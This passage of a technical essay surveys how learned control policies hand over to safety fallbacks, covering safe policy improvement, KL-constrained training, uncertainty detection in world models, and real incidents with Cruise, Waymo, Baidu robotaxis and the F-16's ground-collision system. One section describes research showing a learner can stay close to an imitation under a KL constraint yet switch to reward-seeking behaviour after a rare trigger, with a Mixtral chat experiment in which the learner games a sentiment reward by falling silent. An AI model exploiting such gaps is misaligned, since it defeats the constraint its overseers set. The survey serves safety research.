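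A copied policy's behavior in a state it never visited depends on how the policy was built. Training hardly constrains a neural network's actions far from the data. With a small, finite set of states, the rule for unvisited states is explicit, as in research on "safe policy improvement".

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) looks for a better policy using only a fixed dataset collected by a baseline policy, without further trials. Optimising freely would take a very large dataset. For a grid of 25 cells with four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and total returns between $-1$ and 1, the paper's formula requires about 8 million samples of every action in every cell to guarantee a result within 0.1 of the optimum with 95% confidence.

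The SPIBB algorithm departs from the baseline policy only where it has enough data. If an action appears in the dataset fewer times than a chosen threshold in some state, the new policy takes it there with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability goes to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value. Suppose the baseline picks among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the last is rare in the data. The new policy keeps 0.2 for the rare action and gives 0.8 to whichever of the other two has the higher estimated value.

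SPIBB needs the baseline's probabilities as input, and when people generated the data, nobody has those written down. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them from the data:

$$\hat\pi_b(a\mid x)=\begin{cases}N(x,a)/N(x) & \text{if } N(x)>0,\\ 1/|\mathcal A| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

SPIBB estimates the baseline policy from how often the baseline took each action in each state. For a state missing from the dataset there are no counts, so the estimate gives every action equal probability. Every action in that state also falls below SPIBB's count threshold, so the new policy copies the estimate and chooses uniformly at random. If one of four actions is to brake, the policy brakes with probability 25%, and the chance that it brakes in five such states in a row is about one in a thousand.

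Simão and colleagues still prove that, with high probability, their method does approximately as well as the true baseline. Their theorem is about the expected return from the initial state. A policy that starts there and departs from the baseline only where it has plenty of data should seldom reach a state missing from a large dataset, so its random behaviour in those states hardly affects the average. The theorem is a good reason to run the policy alone from its usual start, but it doesn't justify giving it control in a state that some other policy has reached.

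Knowing the baseline exactly would fix the random actions but would not guarantee safety. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) points out that SPIBB assumes the baseline is safe. SPIBB guarantees approximate improvement on the baseline's return, but it does not limit the actual risk.

### Staying close to an imitation

Some methods keep the learner close to a trusted policy at every step instead of switching between the two. Developers of language models often do this when they train a model further with reinforcement learning. They penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the learner $\pi$ and a base policy $\beta$:

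$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}.$$

The divergence is large if $\pi$ often takes actions that $\beta$ almost never takes, and infinite if $\pi$ ever takes an action that $\beta$ never takes. Limiting the divergence is therefore an attractive safety constraint when $\beta$ is the trusted policy itself. But $\beta$ is usually only a learned imitation of the trusted policy. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a learner can then stay close to the imitation and still be far from the trusted policy.

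One reason is that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose the trusted driver never turns left at a certain junction. An imitation trained on limited data can't rule out a left turn, so it gives that turn a probability of 0.1%. The divergence of the trusted driver from the imitation is only about 0.001, and a learner that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it. But the learner turns left one time in a thousand, so its divergence from the trusted driver is infinite.

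Their main theorem is more worrying because it shows that a learner can exploit this gap in new situations. It concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the trusted policy and gives more weight to models with shorter programs. For any such model $\nu$ and any event $E$ that has never happened, we can define a second model $\nu'$ that makes the same predictions as $\nu$ until $E$ happens and afterwards predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. As in the two-environments argument, all the data so far fit $\nu$ and $\nu'$ equally well.

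The imitator therefore can't rule out $\nu'$. If the program for $\nu'$ is $\Delta$ bits longer than the program for $\nu$, its weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of $\nu$, about one millionth for $\Delta=20$. Once $E$ happens, a learner can switch to the reward-seeking behaviour with a KL divergence from the imitator that depends on $\Delta$ and not on the length of the rest of the episode. Until $E$ happens, more training data doesn't reduce the weight of $\nu'$ relative to $\nu$. As the data grows, the simplest events that haven't yet happened become more complex, so $E$ must too, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this effect is extremely slow. If the reward is flawed, as they assume, the behaviour that earns the most reward may be what the constraint was meant to prevent.

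Another experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, both as the base policy and to write a student's replies in a chat. The learner played the teacher and was rewarded according to how positive a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. It had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for the conversation. The learner used much of this budget early on to switch to empty messages. The student then tended to say nothing too, which the classifier scored as neutral.

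A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, in probability. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent like this. GPT-3.5 picked the base model's transcript over the 20-nat learner's in about 89% of comparisons.

The experiment supports the part of the argument that says a learner can push an imitation into simple behaviour that the original people would rarely show, while staying close to the imitation. Cohen and colleagues say that it does not directly confirm the theorem, which concerns an ideal imitator that no computer can run. They propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model gives it and requests help when the models disagree. With high probability, a learner that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the trusted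 policy, but nobody has a practical version of the imitator yet.

### Can a model detect that a state is unfamiliar?

We can't tell from the logs whether the fallback is safe in a new state, but we might be able to tell that the state is new. A switching rule could then hand control to the fallback early, while the system is still in states the logs cover. SOOPER depends on something similar, since its calibrated model has to assign high uncertainty wherever its predictions may be wrong. Recent tests suggest that this is hard when the model learns from images.

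In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied world models, which predict the results of actions in a compressed "latent" representation of what the agent sees. They trained models of the kind used in the Dreamer family of algorithms on four simulated control tasks. They also trained five predictors and, like SOOPER, used the disagreement among them to measure uncertainty. They had the world model predict 50 steps ahead from the starting states with the least and the most disagreement, then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the simulated ones.

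From unfamiliar starting states, disagreement among the predictors was high at first but soon fell to the level for familiar states, even though the error in the predicted positions kept growing. Berger and colleagues attribute this to the model's predictions drifting towards parts of the latent space that were well covered in training, whether or not the real system goes there. The predictors give similar outputs in those parts, so the disagreement disappears. The model also overestimated the rewards along the way.

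This could be a serious problem for a rule that predicts the fallback's cost over many steps. The uncertainty penalty would be large for the first few steps and then nearly vanish, even though the predicted path no longer matched reality. If the familiar states were also safe, the predicted cost would be too low, though Berger and colleagues measured rewards, not safety costs. They also examined a model that works directly with joint positions and speeds. Its predictions from unfamiliar states became unstable and its uncertainty was high, which is much better for a switching rule. That comparison covered only one simulated robot, but it suggests that SOOPER's good results on tasks with low-dimensional states may not carry over to tasks that use camera images.

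The experiment also used disagreement to choose the unfamiliar states, so it couldn't reveal new states that cause no disagreement. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested for such states in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*. They trained four different world models in a maze, then opened a door to a room that had been sealed during training. For each uncertainty measure, they computed how often a frame from the new room scored higher than a familiar frame. A measure no better than chance gets 0.5.

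All eleven existing measures tested on DreamerV3 scored below 0.5, so they tended to rate the new room as *more* familiar than the rest of the maze. An ensemble of separately trained models scored 0.21. The new room had the same kind of walls as everywhere else, so the model made sharp predictions about it, and most measures treat a sharp prediction as a confident one. There were exceptions, such as disagreement among latent predictors, which scored 0.83 on a world model called EMERALD.

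In a second test, Wen and colleagues replaced the actions in imagined sequences with random ones and checked whether uncertainty rose. On one world model, OC-STORM, uncertainty from the same kind of latent ensemble rose to about four times its previous level on a walking task but fell slightly on a pendulum task. On DreamerV3, it barely changed. A measure that works on one system therefore may not work on another.

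Wen and colleagues propose their own measure, which estimates how much experience supports each predicted transition. It scored between 0.77 and 0.96 in the maze test and did best on every task in the second test, though on one task the margin was only 1.15 to 1.14. These results are promising, but Wen and colleagues were testing their own measure, and only in simulation.

One detector of unfamiliar states flagged a room after researchers had only repainted its walls. The flag was correct, because the room looked unfamiliar, but the layout had not changed. Even a perfect detector does not show whether the fallback would work in the states it flags.

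### What allows extrapolation

Engineers often extrapolate successfully. The two-environments argument holds only if both environments are possible, and knowledge from outside the logs can rule one of them out.

Physics is often the best source of such knowledge. For the braking robot, an engineer can use the stopping-distance formula to predict the stopping distance at 4 m/s from a deceleration measured at 1 m/s. The prediction holds only if the brakes work equally well at both speeds and on every floor where a handover might happen. This is fairly easy to test, because the brakes work the same way whether or not there is an obstacle ahead. The engineer can drive the robot at 4 m/s across an empty hall, brake, and measure the distance. This tests the fallback at a speed it would never reach on its own, without risking a collision.

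When nobody has a formula, smoothness can take its place. Suppose the fallback's cost-to-go $V$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between states. Then one known value limits the values nearby:

$$V(s')\le V(s)+L\,\|s'-s\|.$$

If the cost-to-go is zero at 1 m/s and rises by at most $L = 2$ per m/s, a handover at up to 3.5 m/s fits within a remaining budget of 5. But $L$ has to come from outside the logs. Logged data can only give a lower bound on $L$, because the cost may rise more steeply in unrecorded states.

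Collisions can also break the assumption altogether. If any contact counts as a full violation, a robot that stops a centimetre short of a wall incurs no cost, while one that just touches the wall incurs the full cost.

It's safer to assume that the dynamics are smooth, as Wendl and colleagues do for SOOPER, but small errors can still grow from step to step. If each step can stretch the difference between two states by 10%, an error of 1 cm can become about 1.2 m after 50 steps. Someone also has to choose the smoothness limit. Prashant and Easwaran note that safety certificates based on Gaussian processes, a standard way to model smooth functions, need some knowledge of the domain.

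Partial knowledge of the dynamics can also help. Galesloot and colleagues assume that the engineer knows which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, but not how likely the transitions are. They estimate a range for each probability from the data, and block actions whose worst-case risk within those ranges is too high. An unvisited state has no data, so each range there covers almost everything from 0 to 1. If every action in that state could lead to a crash, they may all fail the test. The algorithm then allows the actions that come closest to passing, and the guarantee no longer applies.

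Even so, the method worked well on four simulated benchmarks. On the largest, a version of Pacman, the worst 1% of runs with blocking did better than the average run without it.

An explicit control law determines what the fallback will do in any state, but not what happens next. Knowing the dynamics isn't enough on its own. Rajaraman and colleagues show that knowing the dynamics exactly improves the guarantee for imitating a deterministic expert by a factor of at least $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the episode length. For an episode of 100 steps, that factor is 10. No method eliminates the loss entirely, because the expert's actions in unseen states are still unknown.

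Engineers who have a control law and an accurate model can sometimes prove that the fallback recovers from every state in a region, including many it has never visited. Such a proof usually assumes that the controller receives the true state and that the motors and brakes carry out its commands. The first assumption can fail on a real robot, where a speed sensor on a locked wheel reads zero while the robot is still sliding.

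## What goes wrong with fallbacks on real systems

The robot with the locked wheel shows a problem that a better control law can't fix. A fallback on a real machine never receives the state $s$ itself. It receives an observation $o(s)$, such as wheel speeds, camera images and laser measurements, and two different states can produce the same observation. A fallback without memory then has to act the same way in both:

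$$o(s_1)=o(s_2)\ \Rightarrow\ \hat\pi(o(s_1))=\hat\pi(o(s_2)).$$

A robot's wheel speed reads zero both when it is standing on a ramp with its brakes on and when it is sliding across a wet floor with locked wheels. The fallback should hold the brakes on the ramp, but on the wet floor it should ease them until the wheels grip again. If the fallback chooses its action from wheel speed alone, it will be wrong in one of the two states.

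Some of the most detailed public records of fallbacks in use concern driverless taxis and fighter aircraft. They show how fallbacks behave, but they are not evidence about reinforcement learning, because the accounts don't establish that a reinforcement learner was in control before any of the handovers. (SOOPER's race car was a reinforcement learner, but it drove in a small test arena.)

### A misread collision

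On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise commissioned an investigation and later gave the report to California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). The report includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

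Exponent found that the taxi may not have been able to avoid the first impact. A fallback caused the movement that followed. After a collision, Cruise's software chose between an emergency stop, which left the car where it was, and an "outermost lane stop", which moved it out of traffic. The choice depended on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Exponent describes both stops as prescribed responses, although other parts of the software used deep learning to predict how people and vehicles would move.

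The pedestrian was lying on the road in front of the car. Just before the impact, the car's lidar detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore located her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over.

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, began moving again about 0.05 seconds later, and reached 7.7 mph. It was already in the outermost lane, which should have counted as an acceptable place to stop, but the lane edge had the wrong label in the car's stored map. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was despite misreading the collision.

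A side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't classify or track them. So the raw images distinguished a person under the car from an empty road, unlike the wheel speeds in the ramp example, but that information didn't reach the few variables that determined the choice of manoeuvre.

The car eventually stopped because of a much cruder signal, which was that its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. This put the car into a "degraded state" 5.8 seconds after the impact and triggered an immediate stop, and the car came to rest three seconds later. Cruise had five such states, ranging from a minor fault that let the car finish its shift to a total loss of the main driving system, after which it could only stop in its lane. These states were responses to malfunctions, but the system had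 misread the scene, and Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident.

Cruise recalled the software on all 950 affected units. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the car would have stayed still with the updated version. Staying still was right in this case, but it isn't safe after every collision, because a stationary car in a live lane can cause another crash. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, had already opened an inquiry in December 2022 into reports of Cruise cars braking too hard or becoming immobilised, and it notes that both can increase the risk of a crash. Making the fallback always stop therefore doesn't remove the need for a good estimate of the state.

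### Fallbacks with memory

Many controllers base their actions on past observations as well as the current one. A simple cruise control, for example, adds up its past speed errors so that it can hold its speed on a slope. For a target of 1 m/s, it could set the robot's acceleration to

$$u=K_p(1-v)+K_i z,$$

where $v$ is the current speed and $z$ is the integral of the error $1-v$ over time. Two robots at the same position and speed can then receive very different commands, depending on $z$. Asking what this fallback would do in a given state has no definite answer until someone specifies $z$ as well.

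Suppose a learner drives along a crowded corridor at 0.5 m/s for a minute while the fallback cruise control runs in the background, not controlling the robot. The error of 0.5 m/s adds up to $z=30$ metres. When the fallback takes over with $K_p=1$ and $K_i=0.1$, it accelerates hard, and the robot reaches about 3.5 m/s before settling back towards 1 m/s. When the same controller starts alone from a standstill on a level floor, it never exceeds about 1.07 m/s. Data from its own driving would therefore not reveal this problem, which control engineers call windup.

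Resetting $z$ to zero at the handover fixes this case but causes trouble elsewhere. On a ramp with a 10% gradient, the accumulated error is what keeps the robot moving against gravity. After a reset, the robot slows from 1 m/s to about 0.2 m/s before it recovers. Engineers can instead choose $z$ so that the fallback's first command equals the learner's last one:

$$z=\frac{u_{\text{last}}-K_p(1-v)}{K_i}.$$

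This avoids a jolt, but the fallback starts by continuing what the learner was doing, which may be what led to the danger.

A recurrent neural network has the same problem, usually with no such simple formula for setting its memory. Its memory is a list of numbers that summarises past observations, which the network uses to choose the next action. If the network runs in the background while another policy drives, its memory reflects a history that the fallback's own driving would never have produced. If engineers reset it, its memory returns to its usual value for the start of an episode, even though the robot may be moving at 4 m/s towards an obstacle. The fallback can therefore be in a combination of state and memory it has never visited, even if it has visited the state before. Its feasible set has to consist of pairs $(s,z)$ of state and memory, and tests have to vary both.

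### The time a handover takes

The feasible set of the braking robot was $x\ge v^2/2b$, which assumes that the brakes work instantly. If $\tau$ seconds pass between the decision to brake and the start of braking, the robot needs

$$x\ge v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

A half-second delay raises the distance it needs at 4 m/s from 4 m to 6 m. At the fallback's usual 1 m/s, the same delay adds only half a metre, so a test at that speed could easily make the delay look unimportant.

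The Cruise collision shows how short the available time can be. Exponent calculated that, given the delay in the brakes, the car would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid the pedestrian. At that moment she had only just landed in the lane, and the car was 6.55 m from the point of contact. It first commanded braking 0.25 seconds before contact, which slowed it only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

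If the fallback is a person at a remote desk, the delay also depends on how many other vehicles need help. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, another robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages.

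A queue can fail suddenly when demand rises, and testing one car at a time would never reveal this. If 20 workers each answer one request a minute, and 15 requests a minute come in from cars, the cars rarely wait long. At 30 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front.

Emergency services had trouble reaching Waymo too. Mary Ellen Carroll of the city's Department of Emergency Management said dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. Emergency personnel waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator stalled cars had obstructed first responders' vehicles in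 a "small number of instances". In practice, firefighters and police officers had become the fallback for the remote staff. At a later city hearing, officials and Waymo agreed that first responders were having to move disabled cars too often, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*.

Waymo's director of product management told the hearing that the company can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars don't need to contact remote staff at each dark junction (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This should shorten the queue considerably, but it also removes a human check, so the cars' own decisions at dark junctions have to be reliable enough without it.

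### Faults that also disable the fallback

A fallback is most valuable if it fails independently of the main system. Suppose the main system fails on one trip in a thousand, and the fallback fails one time in a thousand when it is needed. If the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in a million. But if 5% of the main system's failures have a cause that also disables the fallback, both fail on about 51 trips in a million. Making the fallback more reliable in other situations would hardly reduce that number.

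The San Francisco power cut was partly an example of this. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that it knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, so the event that led cars to request help may also have cut some of them off from the people who could give it. Waymo's explanation is the surge in requests, and it doesn't mention lost connections. Both explanations could be true, and the public accounts don't show how much each cause contributed.

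Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that self-driving vehicles generally stop and request remote help when they are unsure. He called the stoppage an "operational management failure" and said it did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. This is consistent with Waymo's account, in which requesting help worked until too many cars did it at once. According to a post on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others. To clear such a jam, an operator may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles every car separately.

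Another mass stoppage followed in Wuhan, China, in 2026, when more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped because of what police called a "system malfunction". Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Police reported no injuries. One passenger saw a message on the screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out alone.

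Police didn't explain the malfunction, so we can't tell whether the cars stopped because a fallback worked as designed or because their driving system failed. But with so many cars stopping on one evening, a common cause seems much more likely than separate faults. Stopping is a reasonable response for one car with a fault, since staff can reach it and other traffic can usually get around it. When 100 cars stop, it is harder for staff to reach them all and for traffic to get around them.

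In the Cruise collision, the main system and the fallback shared a weakness, even though nothing had broken. The software lost track of the pedestrian shortly before the impact, and the collision detector used the same tracking data to decide where the car had hit her. A separate sensor, such as a pressure sensor under the car, could have given the fallback evidence that didn't depend on lidar tracking. Independent sensors cost money and can fail too, but a second algorithm that uses the same faulty tracking data offers little protection against this kind of error.

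### States that nobody can safely set up

Engineers can test the robot's brakes at 4 m/s in an empty hall. A manoeuvre that follows a collision is harder to test, because its outcome depends on what the car has hit and where that person or object is now. Engineers can put a dummy under a car, but they first have to think of the position that will produce misleading sensor readings.

After the accident, Cruise searched its past driving data and ran simulations to find when the same error could recur. The review took about three weeks, partly because the circumstances were rare. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could happen again every 10 million to 100 million miles. The tenfold range shows how hard it was to estimate the risk even after the company knew what to look for.

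Cruise could easily have missed the problem in its earlier driving. The accident was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in over five million miles. If such collisions happened once per 10 million miles, the chance of at least one in five million miles would be about 39%, and if they happened once per 100 million miles, it would be about 5%. By the same $3/n$ rule that applied to 3,000 clean episodes, the company would need about 300 million miles without such a failure to show with 95% confidence that the corrected software fails less than once per 100 million miles.

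Simulation is a much cheaper way to cover rare situations. But to reproduce this error, a simulator would have to model what the lidar detects when a person is lying close to the bumper with one leg raised. A simpler simulator that gave the software the pedestrian's true position would have shown the car making the right choice.

### Recovery within a known envelope

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter is a fallback that works well in very dangerous states. It takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, describes a case in which a student pilot had lost consciousness and his jet was less than four seconds from impact. The aircraft rolled upright, pulled into a 5-G climb and levelled off.

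The system can decide when to act because engineers can predict how much height the recovery will need. An early patent, *Aircraft ground collision avoidance and autorecovery systems device*, describes calculating the altitude that the aircraft would lose in a recovery from its current flight state, and using the result to decide when to pull up. A simplified version of that calculation is

$$\Delta h\approx V t_r\sin\theta+\frac{V^2}{(n-1)g}(1-\cos\theta).$$

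Here $V$ is the speed, $\theta$ is the dive angle, $t_r$ is the time needed to roll upright, and $n$ is the load in multiples of gravity. In a 45-degree dive at 250 m/s, with one second to roll and a 5-G pull-up, the aircraft loses about 640 m. At half that speed it loses about 205 m. Always pulling up at 300 m would be too late in the faster dive and needlessly early in the slower one, like the robot that always braked half a metre from the obstacle.

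The calculation needs only a few quantities, most of which the aircraft can measure directly. Auto GCAS uses the jet's position, altitude, bank angle, speed, heading and weight, and compares its path with a stored map of the terrain, as The War Zone's *Watch a Computer Save this G-Stricken F-16 Pilot from Certain Death* explains. Cruise's mislabelled lane edge shows that stored maps can be wrong, but Auto GCAS doesn't have to recognise a person from a partly hidden leg.

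Engineers can also test the recovery without flying close to the ground. A pilot can dive and pull up thousands of metres higher, because the manoeuvre doesn't depend on having a hill underneath, although engineers have to account for the thinner air. After the recovery, the aircraft can keep flying while the pilot regains control, whereas a robotaxi that stops in a busy lane is not in a comparably safe state.

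A pull-up can't save an aircraft from every state. A pilot who enters a box canyon, or attempts a manoeuvre with too little altitude or airspeed, can reach a point where nothing will prevent the crash. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* lists such cases among the accidents the system is meant to address. The system therefore has to act before the aircraft leaves the fallback's feasible set.

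The designers had good reasons not to make Auto GCAS act much earlier. Earlier F-16s had six different manual warning systems, which often annoyed pilots by warning them too soon. Some pilots ignored the systems or switched them off, and the accident rate per flight hour did not change, according to an Auto GCAS specialist quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. An unconscious pilot also couldn't respond to a warning. The designers therefore ranked preventing collisions last among three requirements. According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, the system must first avoid endangering the aircraft or pilot through its own actions, and then avoid interfering with normal flying.

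The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both pages are undated, so the higher count may include one more rescue. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of fatalities from controlled flight into terrain, but confirming that figure would also require a count of the crashes the system failed to prevent.

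The F-16 has to recover within seconds, so its fallback needs an accurate prediction and a fast handover. Slower systems can manage with less accuracy and a slower handover. Suppose a learner controls the cooling of an office building, and the building's old control program is the fallback. If the air warms by 0.1 °C a minute without cooling and is 3 °C below its limit, staff have 30 minutes to notice a problem and switch back. The old program has probably run at most of these temperatures before, and it can keep running indefinitely after the handover, so it doesn't need to find a safe place to stop.

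A server room might warm ten times as fast, which would leave only three minutes. Switching back also helps only if the cooling equipment still works. If the learner has damaged a compressor by turning it on and off too often, the old program will send the right commands to a machine that can no longer carry them out.

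## Predicting whether the fallback would work before relying on it

Auto GCAS can wait until the last few seconds to intervene because it continually compares the height a recovery would need with the height available. A learning agent can apply the same kind of test at every step. The learner's action goes ahead only if the fallback could still satisfy the constraint from the resulting state; otherwise, the fallback acts. SOOPER's switching rule is one version of this test, and engineers have developed several others.

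The safety argument, like SOOPER's, proceeds one step at a time. If the system starts in the fallback's feasible set, neither an action that passes the test nor the fallback's own action can take it out of that set. The fallback no longer has to be safe everywhere, only from the starting state, but the test has to be correct wherever the learner proposes an action, including in states the fallback has never visited.

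Suppose the braking robot chooses a new action every 0.1 s. At 4 m/s, holding its speed for one more step takes it 0.4 m further, and stopping from there takes 4 m, so the learner may hold speed only with at least 4.4 m free. Whether the fallback would still work depends on the action as well as the state. Speeding up at 2 m/s² for one step would require about 4.8 m, and braking gently at 1 m/s² about 4.2 m. With 4.3 m free, the learner could keep control by braking gently. If it chose to hold its speed, the fallback would brake fully instead and stop the robot with 0.3 m to spare.

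### Simulating the fallback

Model predictive shielding carries out the test by simulation. Before each action, the program does the following:

1. It predicts the state that the learner's proposed action would lead to.
2. It simulates the fallback from that state for up to $T$ steps.
3. If the simulated path keeps the constraint and reaches a certified set $\mathcal{C}$, in which engineers know the fallback can stay safe indefinitely, the learner's action goes ahead.
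4. Otherwise the fallback acts for one step, and the program repeats the test.

The learner can therefore move only among the states

$$\mathcal{R}_T=\big\{s_0:\ \text{under }\hat\pi,\ s_k\in\mathcal{C}\ \text{for some } k\le T,\ \text{and}\ s_0,\dots,s_k\in\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}\big\}.$$

For the robot, $\mathcal{C}$ contains the states in which it is standing still, clear of the obstacle. Without a certified set, no finite simulation would be enough to show that the fallback is safe, because a robot that avoids a crash for $T$ steps could still crash at the next one. Given $\mathcal{C}$, engineers have to establish the fallback's safety only inside that set, which may be small enough for a proof or thorough testing, and they rely on the model's predictions everywhere else.

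Stopping from 4 m/s takes 2 s, or 20 steps. If the program simulates only 10 steps, the robot can't exceed 2 m/s, however much room it has. A short horizon therefore makes the robot slower but not less safe. With 20 steps, the program has to simulate 21 steps ten times a second. That is easy for this robot, but a detailed model of a walking machine may run too slowly. Slow simulation also increases the room the robot needs, as any handover delay does. If each simulation took the full 0.1 s, the robot would need 4.8 m.

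Errors in the model are more dangerous because they can make the test pass when it shouldn't. Suppose the floor is damp and the brakes deliver 1.6 m/s² instead of 2. The learner passes the test at 4.4 m and drives on for one step. The fallback then brakes with 4 m left, but it needs 5 m, so the robot hits the obstacle at about 1.8 m/s. If engineers know the deceleration could be as low as 1.6 m/s², they can run the simulation with that value. The robot is then safe on both floors but always has to keep 5.4 m free at 4 m/s. When the model is learned, engineers may not know how large its errors are, and the tests on image-based world models showed that a learned model's uncertainty estimates can be misleading.

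Random disturbances cause a similar problem, since one simulated path shows only one possible outcome. The program can simulate many paths, but a small risk at each step can still add up. If each learner step had a 0.1% chance of pushing the robot out of the fallback's feasible set, the robot would have about a 45% chance of being pushed out within a minute.

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared simulating the fallback with relying on a learned prediction, using a simulated two-wheeled car in two tasks. In one, the car had to reach a goal inside a square wall without hitting any of four pillars. In the other, it had to drive fast along the edge of a circle without crossing the wall. They used reinforcement learning to train a fallback and a neural network that estimates whether a state is safe. One safety filter relied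 on the network's estimate. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback, and checked that the car reached a safe stop.

With the simulated check, the car had no violations in either task across five random seeds. It had some when the filter used the network's estimate, though fewer than with two comparison methods that trained without a filter. Both filters used a fallback trained in the same way, so the difference probably came from the prediction. Nobody had proved that this fallback worked from any particular state, but the simulated check didn't need a proof because it rejected every action after which the fallback would have failed to stop the car. The whole experiment ran in a simulator, however, so it provides little evidence about what happens when the model is wrong.

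### Doing the work in advance

Before the system runs, engineers can also work out where the fallback succeeds. The Simplex architecture, an older design from control engineering, takes this approach. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes it as switching from an unverified advanced controller to a certified backup when a monitor predicts a loss of safety. Simplex is a form of runtime assurance, in which a simpler, verifiable component supervises one that cannot be verified.

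For the braking robot, the monitor could consist of a single inequality. If the learner can only hold its speed or brake, its action may go ahead when

$$x\ \ge\ 0.1\,v+\frac{v^2}{4}.$$

This takes almost no time to evaluate. The proof behind it also doesn't depend on how the learner chooses actions, so engineers can retrain or replace the learner without redoing the proof, as long as the possible actions stay the same.

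The region is harder to find for a more complicated machine. One method divides the state space into a grid and works backwards from the failures to find the largest set of states from which the machine can avoid them. With 100 values per variable, the robot's distance and speed give 10,000 grid points, but six variables give a trillion. Oh and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables, and the benchmark they used has more than 40 continuous observations. For larger systems, engineers can certify a smaller region by hand, which usually makes the system more cautious, or use an approximation that may be wrong.

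Simplex therefore replaces the assumption about the fallback with a proof that also covers unvisited states. The proof makes its own assumptions, such as how well the brakes grip. If engineers derived the inequality for a dry floor, the monitor will give the same answer on a damp one, where stopping may take longer.

### Intervening gradually

A yes-or-no test leads to abrupt handovers. The learner may drive at full speed until the test fails, at which point the fallback takes over and brakes fully. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a policy that didn't account for its filter kept proposing unsafe actions, so control switched back and forth. Malaniya and colleagues describe one remedy, dynamic model predictive shielding, in which a planner looks for another safe action that also makes progress on the task.

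Control barrier functions adjust the learner's action instead of replacing it. They use a margin $h(s)$, which is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge, and require

$$\dot h(s)\ge-\alpha\,h(s),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but it has to stop shrinking when it reaches zero.

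A suitable $h$ is often hard to write down for a complicated system. A backup control barrier function obtains it from the fallback's predicted path. At each control step, the program simulates the fallback for a fixed time and records the distance from danger along the path and how far inside the certified set the path ends. It then calculates how the current action would change each margin, and picks the action closest to the learner's proposal for which every margin satisfies the inequality. As in model predictive shielding, the learner stays in states from which the fallback safely reaches $\mathcal{C}$ in time. Kim and colleagues define a backup policy in the same way, with a known terminal set and a fixed return time.

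The braking robot comes closest to the obstacle where it stops, so its margin is $h=x-v^2/4$. If $u$ is its acceleration, the condition becomes

$$u\ \le\ 2\Big(\frac{\alpha h}{v}-1\Big).$$

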